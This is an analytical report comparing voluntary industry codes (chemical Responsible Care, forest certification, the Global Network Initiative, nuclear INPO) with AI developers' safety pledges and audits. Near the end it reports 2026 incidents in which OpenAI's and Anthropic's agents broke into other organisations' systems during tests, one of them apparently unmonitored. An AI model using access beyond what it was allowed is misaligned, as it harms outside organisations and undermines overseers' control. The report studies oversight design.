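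An early version of the study, which used data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no average reduction in pollution per employee. In some calculations, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The final estimate, from 3,278 plants, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the owner's other plants.

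### Why poor performers join

A heavy polluter has a lot to gain from looking responsible because it is a likely target for lawsuits and inspections. If nobody checks on members, it can join the code to improve its reputation without following the rules. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the participants it was least meant for.

Suppose membership is worth $1 million a year to a clean company and $5 million to a dirty one. Complying with the code would cost the clean company $0.5 million a year, because it already does most of what the code requires, and the dirty one $8 million. The clean company joins and complies. If the dirty company had to comply, it would lose $3 million a year, so it would stay out. Without audits, it joins, does nothing and gains $5 million a year. As outsiders learn what kind of companies belong, membership becomes less valuable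 to the clean company too, and it may leave. King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care had reached that stage.

Audits deter the dirty company from pretending to comply only if failing one costs it enough. If auditors catch it half the time and the association quietly expels it, pretending is still worth an average of $2.5 million a year, compared with nothing for staying out. Expulsion would remove the temptation only if it left the company more than $5 million worse off than if it had never joined, for instance because customers stopped buying from it.

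### What led to compulsory audits

By 2002 the code had lost much of its depth. Debra Phillips, who later ran the programme for the association, wrote that 87 percent of its requirements went beyond the law in 1988 but only 25 percent did in 2002. Performance had also levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight.

Some of the pressure came from customers. In September 1999, Ford and General Motors told their direct suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* reports that customers objected to the code's vagueness and to verification by other companies in the industry.

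In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for the reforms, citing a federal report that found it had a direct role. The association pointed to its new audits when it answered Lenox's criticism in 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But King and Lenox noted in their paper that the programme was already moving towards outside verification, so their findings probably added to existing pressure.

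Members argued hard over the change. Some feared that audits would replace an ethical commitment with paperwork, and others doubted that management systems improved performance at all. The industry was also in a downturn, and no company wanted another audit. The association's board, made up of executives from the companies that would have to pay for the audits, still voted for them in June 2002, about fourteen years after adopting the code. Bulk Transporter's *ACC board authorizes Responsible Care changes* (2002) reports that the board also decided to publish each company's performance every year.

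Outsiders did not gain influence in every respect. The association disbanded its Public Advisory Panel, which had served since 1989. In a parting statement, the panel warned that the industry would not win public confidence unless the panel's successors had an important part in the industry's decisions.

### What the audits changed

Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a working system for setting and reviewing goals. They do not require any particular level of emissions. The company must renew its certificate every three years.

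Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the audits began. They used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant change in accidents.

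These results do not rule out a small benefit. The data end three years after the deadline for the first audits. Companies had also known since 2002 that audits were coming, so any improvements they made in preparation would count toward the period before certification. Still, two studies of different outcomes did not find the improvement the audits' supporters had expected.

Audits under other programmes may have worked better. In an earlier draft, Vidovic and colleagues noted that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 had found larger pollution cuts at certified plants than at others. The association modelled its own audits on that standard, so it is unclear why the results differed. The reason may be that companies that choose certification are more committed than those whose association requires it.

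The audits have at least lasted. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants are under outside audit and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is hard to tell whether the code contributed to that fall.

### Benefits that emissions data miss

The code was meant to improve other things besides toxic releases. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized companies in the 1990s. Some companies said that Responsible Care had changed little, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. But all 16 had started to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and nearly all had involved employees more in relations with local communities.

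The code may also have prevented accidents, which would matter more to people living near a plant than a few percent of routine emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership improved safety. This is the strongest evidence in the code's favour, and it comes from the same two economists who found that members polluted more. Audits were not yet compulsory in those years, so a code can apparently work without them when companies have strong reasons of their own to comply. Companies have such a reason to prevent explosions, which destroy their own plants, but less reason to cut routine pollution, which mostly harms other people.

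The claim that the code protected the industry's reputation is a weaker defence of it. King reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. That helped shareholders, but it does not show that the public was safer. King and Lenox had warned that an association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem without addressing it. If a code calms the public while members' pollution stays the same, it removes some of the pressure that might have led to stricter rules.

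### Who had the power to expel

Chemical distributors had their own code, and their association did expel members. It suspended several for missing a self-assessment deadline in 1992, and in 1995 it expelled three that refused to submit their policies to an outside verifier. In 1998 it made on-site audits by an outside firm compulsory, and nine more companies refused and lost their membership. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 visits and had told three companies to fix their systems and pay for a second audit.

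The distributors acted four years before the manufacturers, largely because their suppliers had power over them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and supply contracts gave manufacturers the right to inspect. Distributors faced a different inspection from each supplier and wanted one audit that would satisfy them all. A distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers could lose the products it sold. The association never published the names of the companies it expelled, so this threat depended on what suppliers found out for themselves.

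*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade association codes, covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one code tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The codes that did not attract poor performers had a history of expelling non-compliant members. Lenox presents the link to expulsion as speculation, and with only four codes, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern.

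Expulsion is also close to the harshest penalty an association can impose. Fines may break competition law, and a company can escape any other punishment by resigning. Some chemical companies reportedly did resign when the association pressed them to improve. The American nuclear industry's safety institute had more power because it was backed by a government regulator. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its findings on a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

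### What AI pledges have

The White House accord of September 2026 provided for outside audits from the start, whereas the chemical industry took about fourteen years to agree on them. But the accord's auditors will assess each company's internal controls, much as the chemical auditors assess management systems. They would also need to measure results to find out whether a developer's models have become safer.

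None of the pledges that governments brokered between 2023 and 2026 provides for expulsion, and the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria do not mention it. Adverse selection may matter less in AI than in chemicals, because nearly all the leading American developers have signed at least one pledge. The greater danger is that they sign and then do little. Expulsion would discourage this only if expelled developers lost something they valued.

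Large customers, such as banks or hospitals, could make failing an audit or losing membership costly for an AI developer by refusing to buy from it. Chemical manufacturers could likewise refuse to deal with distributors, but they had promised in their own code to check on the companies they dealt with. The AI pledges put no such duty on customers.

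## Competition between rival forest certification schemes

Timber buyers had no duty to check on loggers either, but from the 1990s many began to ask for wood with a sustainability label. Forest owners could choose between rival schemes, each with its own label and rules. The weaker schemes became more demanding, at least on paper. If buyers had treated all the labels alike, owners would have chosen the cheapest, and the schemes would have competed by relaxing their standards.

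### A standard, an auditor, a label and a buyer

To get a certificate, a forest owner must manage the land to a written standard and let an outside auditor check. Under Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) rules, auditors do a full assessment every five years and a smaller one every year. They read management plans, accounts and contracts, talk to workers and neighbours, and publish a summary of the failings they find. Every company that handles the wood between the forest and the shop also needs a certificate before the product can carry the label. Certification costs money, so the system depends on buyers who insist on certified wood.

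*Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) describes how the FSC grew out of the failure to agree on a binding forest convention. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, developing countries led by Malaysia rejected the convention because they feared it would hold back their economies. Environmental groups and their allies founded the FSC a year later. Its members vote on standards in three equally weighted chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. Rich and poor countries have equal weight within each chamber.

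The timber industry responded with its own schemes. The American Forest & Paper Association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and required its members to join. In Finland, Sweden and Germany, associations of small landowners created the body now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which approves national schemes and later approved SFI. The landowners thought that environmental campaigners dominated the FSC. They also objected to annual audits, which are of little use to a family that doesn't cut trees every year. By April 2011, PEFC had certified 60 percent more land than the FSC.

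### How public comparison raised the weaker schemes

According to Overdevest and Zeitlin, big retailers adopted policies favouring the FSC only after environmental groups had campaigned against these companies. Governments also became important customers, and Britain, Germany, Japan and at least five others came to accept private certificates as evidence that the wood they bought was legal or sustainable.

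Environmental groups then published detailed comparisons of the FSC and its rivals, hoping that buyers would reject the industry schemes. The industry schemes changed their rules instead. Overdevest had studied this process in a 2010 article on "ratcheting" forest standards, and the later paper with Zeitlin lists what the industry schemes had lacked at the start:

- a governing body that included interests outside the industry
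- independent audits
- consultation with people affected by the logging
- regular revision of the standard
- criteria based on performance in the forest

By 2010 the competing schemes had moved closer to the FSC on all five. For example, SFI adopted a three-chamber structure like the FSC's (Kadam, *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification*, 2022). The comparisons continued, and WWF's *Certification Assessment Tool V3* (2015) assessed PEFC's requirements and its procedures for enforcing them.

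Suppose FSC certification costs an owner $5 per cubic metre of wood and an industry scheme costs $1. If a large retailer accepts either label, most owners will choose the industry scheme. Campaigners then point out that the scheme has no independent audits, and the retailer says it will accept only audited wood. The scheme adds audits, which raises its cost to $2.50, and the retailer accepts its label again. The scheme has no reason to go further until the retailer asks for more. The FSC, which still costs $5, now has a reason to make its own rules cheaper to meet. Competition can therefore raise the weaker standard and lower the stricter one, and how far each moves depends on what buyers will accept.

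Overdevest and Zeitlin concede that the comparisons mostly covered written standards rather than what happened in the forests. Four of the five changes also concern how a scheme operates. An independent auditor, for example, makes it harder to break a rule on logging near streams but does not make the rule stricter.

### More rules and stricter rules

Scholars disagreed for years about whether competing schemes were racing to the bottom or ratcheting up. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that they often disagreed because they were measuring different things. They separated three:

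- Scope is the range of issues that a standard addresses.
- Prescriptiveness is how many of those issues have mandatory requirements.
- Policy settings are the levels at which the requirements are set, such as the largest area an owner may clear at once.

They applied these measures to the FSC's American standard and SFI's, covering 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The scope of both standards hardly changed, although both began to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's did so faster, so the gap widened. SFI often used language similar to the FSC's but without the costly mandatory thresholds.

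Policy settings were harder to summarise because a limit on clearing and a rule on workers' rights can't be added together. The researchers therefore compared most settings in words. The table gives some examples.

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights |
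| Turning forest over to other uses | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Only restoration work on public land | Support for conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore old growth |
| Threatened species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |
| Right to organise | Workers free to associate and advocate, with a way to resolve disputes | Obey the law and train people on workers' rights |

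SFI's rule on the right to organise shows how a standard can get longer without getting much stricter. American companies already have to obey labour law, so the only new duty is the training. A scheme could add twenty such rules while keeping or even raising its limit on clearing, and a count of requirements would still show progress. Judge-Lord and colleagues found that the rules the FSC added were more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's additions may even have benefited them. The count of 57 new commitments in Meta's 2026 framework likewise doesn't show whether the framework became stricter.

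These findings seem to contradict the earlier account of convergence, but the two studies looked at different parts of the schemes. Overdevest and Zeitlin emphasised governance and auditing, and most of their evidence predates 2011. Judge-Lord and colleagues left auditing out and compared the written rules for forestry in later years. The industry schemes could have caught up on governance and auditing while their forestry rules fell further behind. Neither study proves that competition caused the changes. For instance, both schemes might have begun to address carbon in 2010 because of wider concern about climate change.

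A voluntary code can also become stricter in one respect and weaker in another. *Inside the Velvet Glove*, a study of the Canadian mining industry's sustainability programme, found that the programme survived a fall in the benefits of membership by making some aspects less stringent ("hollowing") and others more stringent ("fortifying").

Even a stricter standard may not apply to most labelled products. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, reviewed SFI's 2022 standards and reported that the overwhelming majority of SFI-labelled wood and paper does not come from forests certified under SFI's forest management standard. SFI also certifies mills under a separate document that covers how they buy wood. A buyer who compared only the two forest management standards would therefore learn little about most SFI products.

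### Pressure on the stricter scheme

The FSC relaxed some of its rules. It simplified procedures for small forests and let their owners apply as a group, audited small landowners less often, and created a second label based on the percentage of certified wood. Overdevest and Zeitlin object to treating every such change as a weakening. They have a good case on audits, since checking a small wood less often in years without logging gives up little protection. The second label is harder to defend if shoppers don't notice how it differs from the first. *Biodiversity conservation through forest certification* reports that the FSC later made its international standards more prescriptive, after critics complained that its national rules were inconsistent.

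*Setting the bar* (McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski, 2009) compared forestry rules in 47 jurisdictions and found that private standards had developed in line with differences in public policy. If private standards are strictest where the law is already strict, complying with them takes less extra effort than their wording suggests.

Forest certification was created to reduce tropical deforestation, but it has had the least success in the tropics, and most certified forests are in richer countries. According to Overdevest and Zeitlin, the competing schemes covered more than a quarter of the world's managed forest land by 2012, with a far smaller share in the global south. Most producers there could not afford certification, needed outside help to meet the standards, and had few local customers who wanted the label.

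Certification also has little influence on a farmer who clears a forest to plant soybeans, because the farmer doesn't need to sell labelled timber. Kadam writes that the environmental effects of certification are still unclear, partly because researchers have lacked long-term data from the forests and relied on audit reports. Kadam found positive associations between FSC certification and biodiversity worldwide, and between SFI's rules for mills and good logging practice in the American state of Georgia, but neither result shows that certification slows deforestation.

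### Whether AI has a stricter rival

Competition raised forestry standards only because weaker schemes had a stricter one to compete with, outsiders could compare the standards, and buyers cared about the difference. AI meets some of these conditions but has no widely used stricter scheme.

The forest industry had to respond to the FSC, which came first, whereas in AI the companies are moving first. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would resemble SFI at its start, since its founders are the companies it would oversee. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the companies' talks to an essay Demis Hassabis published in July, so they did not begin as a response to a stricter scheme. Outside groups rate AI developers, but a rating is not a certificate that a company must earn to sell to a particular customer.

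The nearest thing to forest certification in AI is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs became the first to hold an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*. But the standard covers how a business governs its agents, a narrower matter than whether a frontier developer can contain its most capable models.

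### Whether outsiders can compare the texts

Researchers have compared AI safety frameworks, as campaigners did with forest standards. They can see which dangers each framework covers and how many of its promises are mandatory. It is much harder to compare how strict the thresholds are, because several AI developers have removed the figures from theirs, whereas campaigners can directly compare two forest schemes' limits on clearing.

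Palm oil producers had a better basis for comparison. In November 2018 their main certification body adopted rules that supporters described as a zero-deforestation standard. The rules used a new method, based heavily on satellite data, to define where a forest begins and ends. AI developers have no comparable shared measure. *Ratcheting up private standards by exploiting coopetition* (2024), which draws on more than 160 interviews, found that critics helped bring about the palm oil rules by pushing leading companies to compete for legitimacy.

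### Whether customers, insurers or investors ask

It is unclear how many business customers ask AI developers to meet a safety standard. Retailers did not ask for FSC wood until campaigners embarrassed them, so weak demand today would not rule out stronger demand later. At least one very large customer has opposed a developer's safety limits. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not allow its technology in autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August.

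Insurers could create demand indirectly, because companies often refuse to deal with suppliers that lack insurance. They have done so before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) points out that fire insurance underwriters founded the American association that writes the fire codes state and local governments adopt as law. With AI, most insurers are withdrawing instead. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A company that can't get cover at any price has no reason to adopt better safeguards for the sake of insurance.

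A few specialist insurers do set conditions. Beazley asks structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, and Munich Re agrees an accuracy target with the customer and pays out if the system misses it. The models that safety researchers worry about most are harder to insure in this way. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to them and the public tests had become too easy.

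Competition between insurers may not make their safety requirements stricter. CSIS also discusses a cyber insurance study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. An insurer that demanded costly precautions risked losing customers to one that did not, much as a strict forest certification scheme can lose forest owners to a cheaper one.

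Another obstacle is that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year. But it would save an insurer that pays out at most $50 million only $250,000 a year on average, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a larger discount than that. Insurers might therefore encourage developers to prevent frequent, moderate losses and still do little about catastrophes.

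Investors bear some of the losses that insurers won't cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. This exposure gives shareholders a reason to ask for stricter safeguards, though it is unclear how many do. But they can lose no more than they have invested, while a catastrophe could cost the public far more.

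## Outside members and assessors in the internet companies' human rights code

The Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental and social groups two-thirds of the votes on its standards. Some internet companies also share control of a voluntary code, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), with their critics. The code covers how companies respond when governments want to censor the internet or get data about users.

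The code followed a scandal over China. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2013), an American digital rights group that helped negotiate the code, trust between internet companies and human rights groups was at an all-time low by 2006. GNI was founded in 2008 by 22 members, according to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung 2025). The founding companies were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

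Members belong to one of four groups: companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* lists 38 members at the end of 2016, five of them companies. By 2024 the initiative had 106 members, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Annual Report 2024*.

Under the code, companies should obey local law but limit the harm when it conflicts with international human rights standards. A company might ask for a government demand in writing, interpret it narrowly or challenge it in court.

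### How an assessment works

A company assesses itself after its first year of membership. After that, outside assessors review it every two or three years, under rules in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

The company must choose its assessor from a pool that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has accredited, and it pays the assessor's fee. For 12 months afterwards, the assessor may not take a job at the company or do other GNI-related work for it, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. A company could still favour an accredited assessor with a reputation for leniency.

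The assessor reviews the company's policies and then usually eight cases, such as an order to remove content. Members from outside the companies suggest cases. The company and the assessor agree on the final list, but the assessor's report must name every suggestion they rejected and explain why. These rules make it harder for a company to pick only cases it handled well. In the 2021/22 round, 68 of the 88 cases were chosen in response to outsiders' suggestions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023).

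Companies may withhold information from the assessor because the law requires it, or to protect trade secrets or their lawyers' advice. The assessor must say whether it saw enough to do the job. The company may write the first draft of the report, which the assessor must verify. The company also gets two chances to correct the text and remove confidential material before GNI's reviewers read it.

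A task force of GNI members then questions the company and the assessor for at least an hour and votes on an initial verdict. The task force has twelve votes: six for companies, three for civil society, two for academics and one for investors. The company under review doesn't vote. Unless there is consensus, a verdict needs eight votes, including at least half of each group. GNI's board makes the final decision.

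The voting form seems to apply this threshold to unfavourable verdicts as well as favourable ones. If so, the six outsiders can't find against a company without three company votes. They can block a favourable verdict much more easily, since two of the three civil society votes are enough. Companies have as many votes as the other three groups combined, although the Global Network Initiative's *Who We Are* describes the four groups as having "equal voice".

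The reviewers look for "a good faith effort" to put the code into practice, "with improvement over time". They don't decide whether the company handled any individual case properly. GNI prefers this test to a fixed rating because technology and law keep changing. But the test has no minimum standard. Suppose one company used to challenge 2 of every 100 unlawful demands and now challenges 4, while another has always challenged 60. The first company can easily show improvement, even though the second protects far more users.

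The Paris Agreement's expectation of "progression" is similarly vague. GNI applies its test more strongly, because its reviewers can also recommend specific changes. A company that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and the next assessor checks what the company did about each recommendation. The task force must treat the company's response as an important factor in its next verdict.

If the board finds against a company, it can require corrective steps, place the company under special review or end its membership. GNI publishes the verdict, but the company can keep its non-public information out of GNI's report. The company must also report the outcome publicly in a format of its choice. Under the toolkit, companies should avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" in these statements, which is sensible because the verdict covers little.

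### What changed between rounds

In its first review, the Global Network Initiative (2012) looked only at the founding companies' policies and procedures. Later rounds also examined cases.

| Round | Companies | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | First review of cases | All compliant |
| 2015/16 | 5 | Facebook and LinkedIn included | All compliant |
| 2018/19 | 11 | First telecoms companies, common toolkit | Progress reported |
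| 2021/22 | 11 | Assessors began to consider new human rights laws | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2024–26 | 14 planned | Members outside the board join the reviews | None in the annual reports listed by July 2026 |

Companies received favourable verdicts in all 19 assessments from the Global Network Initiative's first round (Access Now, *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*), second round (Global Network Initiative, 2016) and fourth round (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023). The Global Network Initiative (2020) also announced progress in the 2018/19 round.

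This record could mean that every company deserved to pass or that the test is easy. In 2016 GNI called the companies "compliant" but defined that as making good-faith efforts and improving over time. The test has therefore changed little since then, though GNI now describes the result more accurately.

Some companies have also dropped off the list. GNI assessed Millicom and Telefónica in 2018/19 but not in the next round, and it assessed BT and Vodafone in 2021/22 but hasn't listed them for the current round. The lists don't include reasons, so it is unclear whether any of these companies wanted to avoid another assessment.

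The code now covers many more kinds of company, including network operators and equipment makers, but it still centres on government demands. A company that collects too much data for its own advertising business could do well in an assessment if it resists governments' requests for that data.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has opened the process to more of its members, but the public may learn less. The 2021/22 report devoted about four pages to each company. Under the new toolkit, the results will appear in a section of GNI's annual report. In July 2026, the newest report on GNI's *Annual reports* page covered 2024, although GNI had planned to decide the first three cases of the current round in the first half of 2025.

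### Two members that resigned

EFF left in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The leaks had shown that companies couldn't talk about secret orders from the American government. In its letter, EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies told GNI about their security. It also doubted that even an independent audit would find weaknesses a government had secretly introduced.

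EFF objected that members were vouching for things they could not check. It didn't accuse any company of breaking the code, and it wrote that other governments imposed similar secrecy. Three months later, the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that companies had also kept some information from the assessors by claiming attorney-client privilege.

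The Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern School resigned from GNI in February 2016, less than 17 months after joining. GNI had just admitted seven telecoms companies as observers. In their resignation letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called the agreement on terms for admitting the telecoms companies premature because GNI still lacked staff, money and a credible, transparent way to evaluate companies. They were arguing that GNI should settle the depth of its code before adding members. In their public explanation, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights explains decision to resign membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) added that the most active participants didn't share a vision of what GNI was for.

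GNI addressed part of the criticism by admitting the telecoms companies as full members in March 2017 and introducing the common toolkit for the next round. It is still small, with eight staff and spending of about $1.4 million in 2024. That year it also began to earn fees by arranging consultations for companies. The fees could make GNI reluctant to offend a company that pays for consultations and also undergoes its assessments.

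### An outside scorecard

Ranking Digital Rights has scored many of the same companies for about a decade without relying on their confidential information. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) covers more than 300 aspects of company policy on governance, free expression and privacy.

Three GNI members led the 2025 ranking of 14 technology companies. According to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, Microsoft scored 50 percent, Alphabet (Google's parent company) 49 and Meta 47. Membership may have helped them, or companies with better policies may have been more willing to join. The scoring may also favour members, since Ranking Digital Rights' *C4. Impact assessment*, part of its 2015 method, lists GNI assessments as a possible source of evidence.

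The trend is less favourable to GNI. Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) reported that companies were stagnating on their main human rights commitments and that some were retreating from transparency altogether. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) mentions small improvements, particularly in what Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent disclose about their governance. None of these three Chinese companies appears on GNI's assessment lists.

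These findings don't directly contradict GNI's verdicts. The latest published verdicts cover conduct up to October 2021, whereas the 2025 index was the first on these platforms in three years. The index also covers subjects outside GNI's main concern, such as targeted advertising, and its general findings describe 14 companies, only some of which belong to GNI. Because the index scores what companies disclose, a company that quietly resisted an unlawful demand might get no credit.

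Ranking Digital Rights has also been more closely connected to GNI than an outside check should be. The World Benchmarking Alliance joined GNI in 2024 and ran the index in 2025. Ranking Digital Rights has since become independent again.

### Whether seats for critics deepened the code

Critics' involvement probably deepened companies' practice in the early years. The best evidence comes from EFF's resignation letter, because a group that was leaving had little reason to flatter GNI. In it, EFF gave "initiatives like the GNI" much of the credit for companies' greater awareness of censorship and surveillance. EFF also noted that many large companies had begun to publish reports on government demands, and that GNI members were handling human rights cases on their own services more quickly. Public anger over China might have produced some of these changes without GNI.

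There is much less evidence of deepening since then. Most of the documented changes brought in more companies or gave more members a part in the reviews, while the test stayed much the same. The recommendations may have led individual companies to do more, but companies can keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't assess their overall effect.

Confidentiality also limits what critics inside GNI can do. A human rights group there can question Google about a case the public will never hear about, but it can't publish what it learns. EFF gave up that access to speak under its own name. A critic who stays and disagrees with a verdict can attach a signed statement to the task force's record, but the public doesn't see the statement.

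GNI therefore gives companies some protection from criticism. A reader who sees that human rights groups endorsed a company may assume they approved of its conduct, when they agreed only that it was making an effort. But critics can withdraw their endorsement by resigning, as EFF and the NYU center did, which is a risk that a company grading itself does not face.

### What AI pledges have copied

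Like GNI, the White House accord of September 2026 uses an outside assessor hired by the company. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would also certify auditors, as GNI does. But the accord's assessor reports to a committee of the company's directors, and none of the pledges that governments brokered gives outside critics a vote on whether a company has done enough. Some developers have let outside assessors work inside the company, but this doesn't give critics a vote either.

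Case selection would be one of the easiest features for AI developers to copy. Outside researchers could ask an auditor to examine why OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI and the auditor chose other cases, they would have to explain why in the report. This would add little work for a developer and make it harder to steer an auditor towards the controls that work best. Developers could also agree to respond to each recommendation at the next review.

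Giving critics votes would be harder. Google and a human rights group can both want to resist a government's demand for user data, even though resisting may cost Google business there. An AI safety group may want a developer to delay its most profitable product, so the two sides have less in common. The reports would also be more sensitive. GNI companies review confidential reports on one another after lawyers check them for breaches of competition law. A report on an AI model might describe ways to get past its safeguards, which the developer would not want its rivals to read.

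GNI's timetable would also be far too slow for AI. Its October 2023 report covered policies and cases from October 2019 to October 2021, so the evidence was two to four years old.

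## Promises made after accidents and incidents

Internet companies wrote a human rights code after a scandal over China, and the American chemical industry adopted its own code after the gas leak at Bhopal. In the second half of 2026, AI developers had a similar reason to promise more. How long such promises last may depend on what companies set up while people are still paying attention.

### Why attention matters and how it fades

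The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls visible failures of this kind focusing events. *After Disaster* (1997) defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or reveal that worse harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. After such an event, people who want stricter rules no longer have to persuade others that the danger is real, and their opponents have to explain why nothing should change. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for about 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

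An event has less effect on policy when no organized group is ready to use it to argue for change. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that environmental groups pressed for new rules after oil spills, but there was no comparable lobby for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them.

The pressure also fades. Suppose a company normally tests its products for four weeks. Just after an accident it is willing to test for ten, but that number falls by one each month. If the company only announces ten weeks of testing, it will be back at four within six months. If it waits a month and then signs a three-year contract with inspectors who will publish any test shorter than nine weeks, it has a reason to keep testing for nine weeks long after the pressure has faded.

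In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), Birkland argues that organisations often publish "lessons learned" after a disaster mainly to show that they have responded, before anyone can know whether they have learned anything.

### What the nuclear industry set up in nine months

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after the same fault. That incident caused no serious damage, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants knew about it.

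By December 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each site about every two years. INPO keeps the findings from the public but tells the industry's chief executives how each plant scored. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because one more accident anywhere could have closed every company's reactors.

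INPO had its own staff and budget, so the inspections continued after public attention faded. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership and charged less to insure plants with good INPO ratings.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed little. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the top executives soon left.

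American reactors averaged about seven automatic emergency shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. The regulator also ordered many changes after the accident, so the drop wasn't all due to INPO. INPO's inspections also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

Most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. AI developers lack that advantage. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil drilling have a safety institute like the nuclear industry's, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobbying group. But the American Petroleum Institute set up the new safety centre itself.

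### What AI companies promised in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI responded by suspending research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also set a new 30-minute deadline for staff to establish that a top-priority alert is false. If they cannot, they are "expected to pause the activity".

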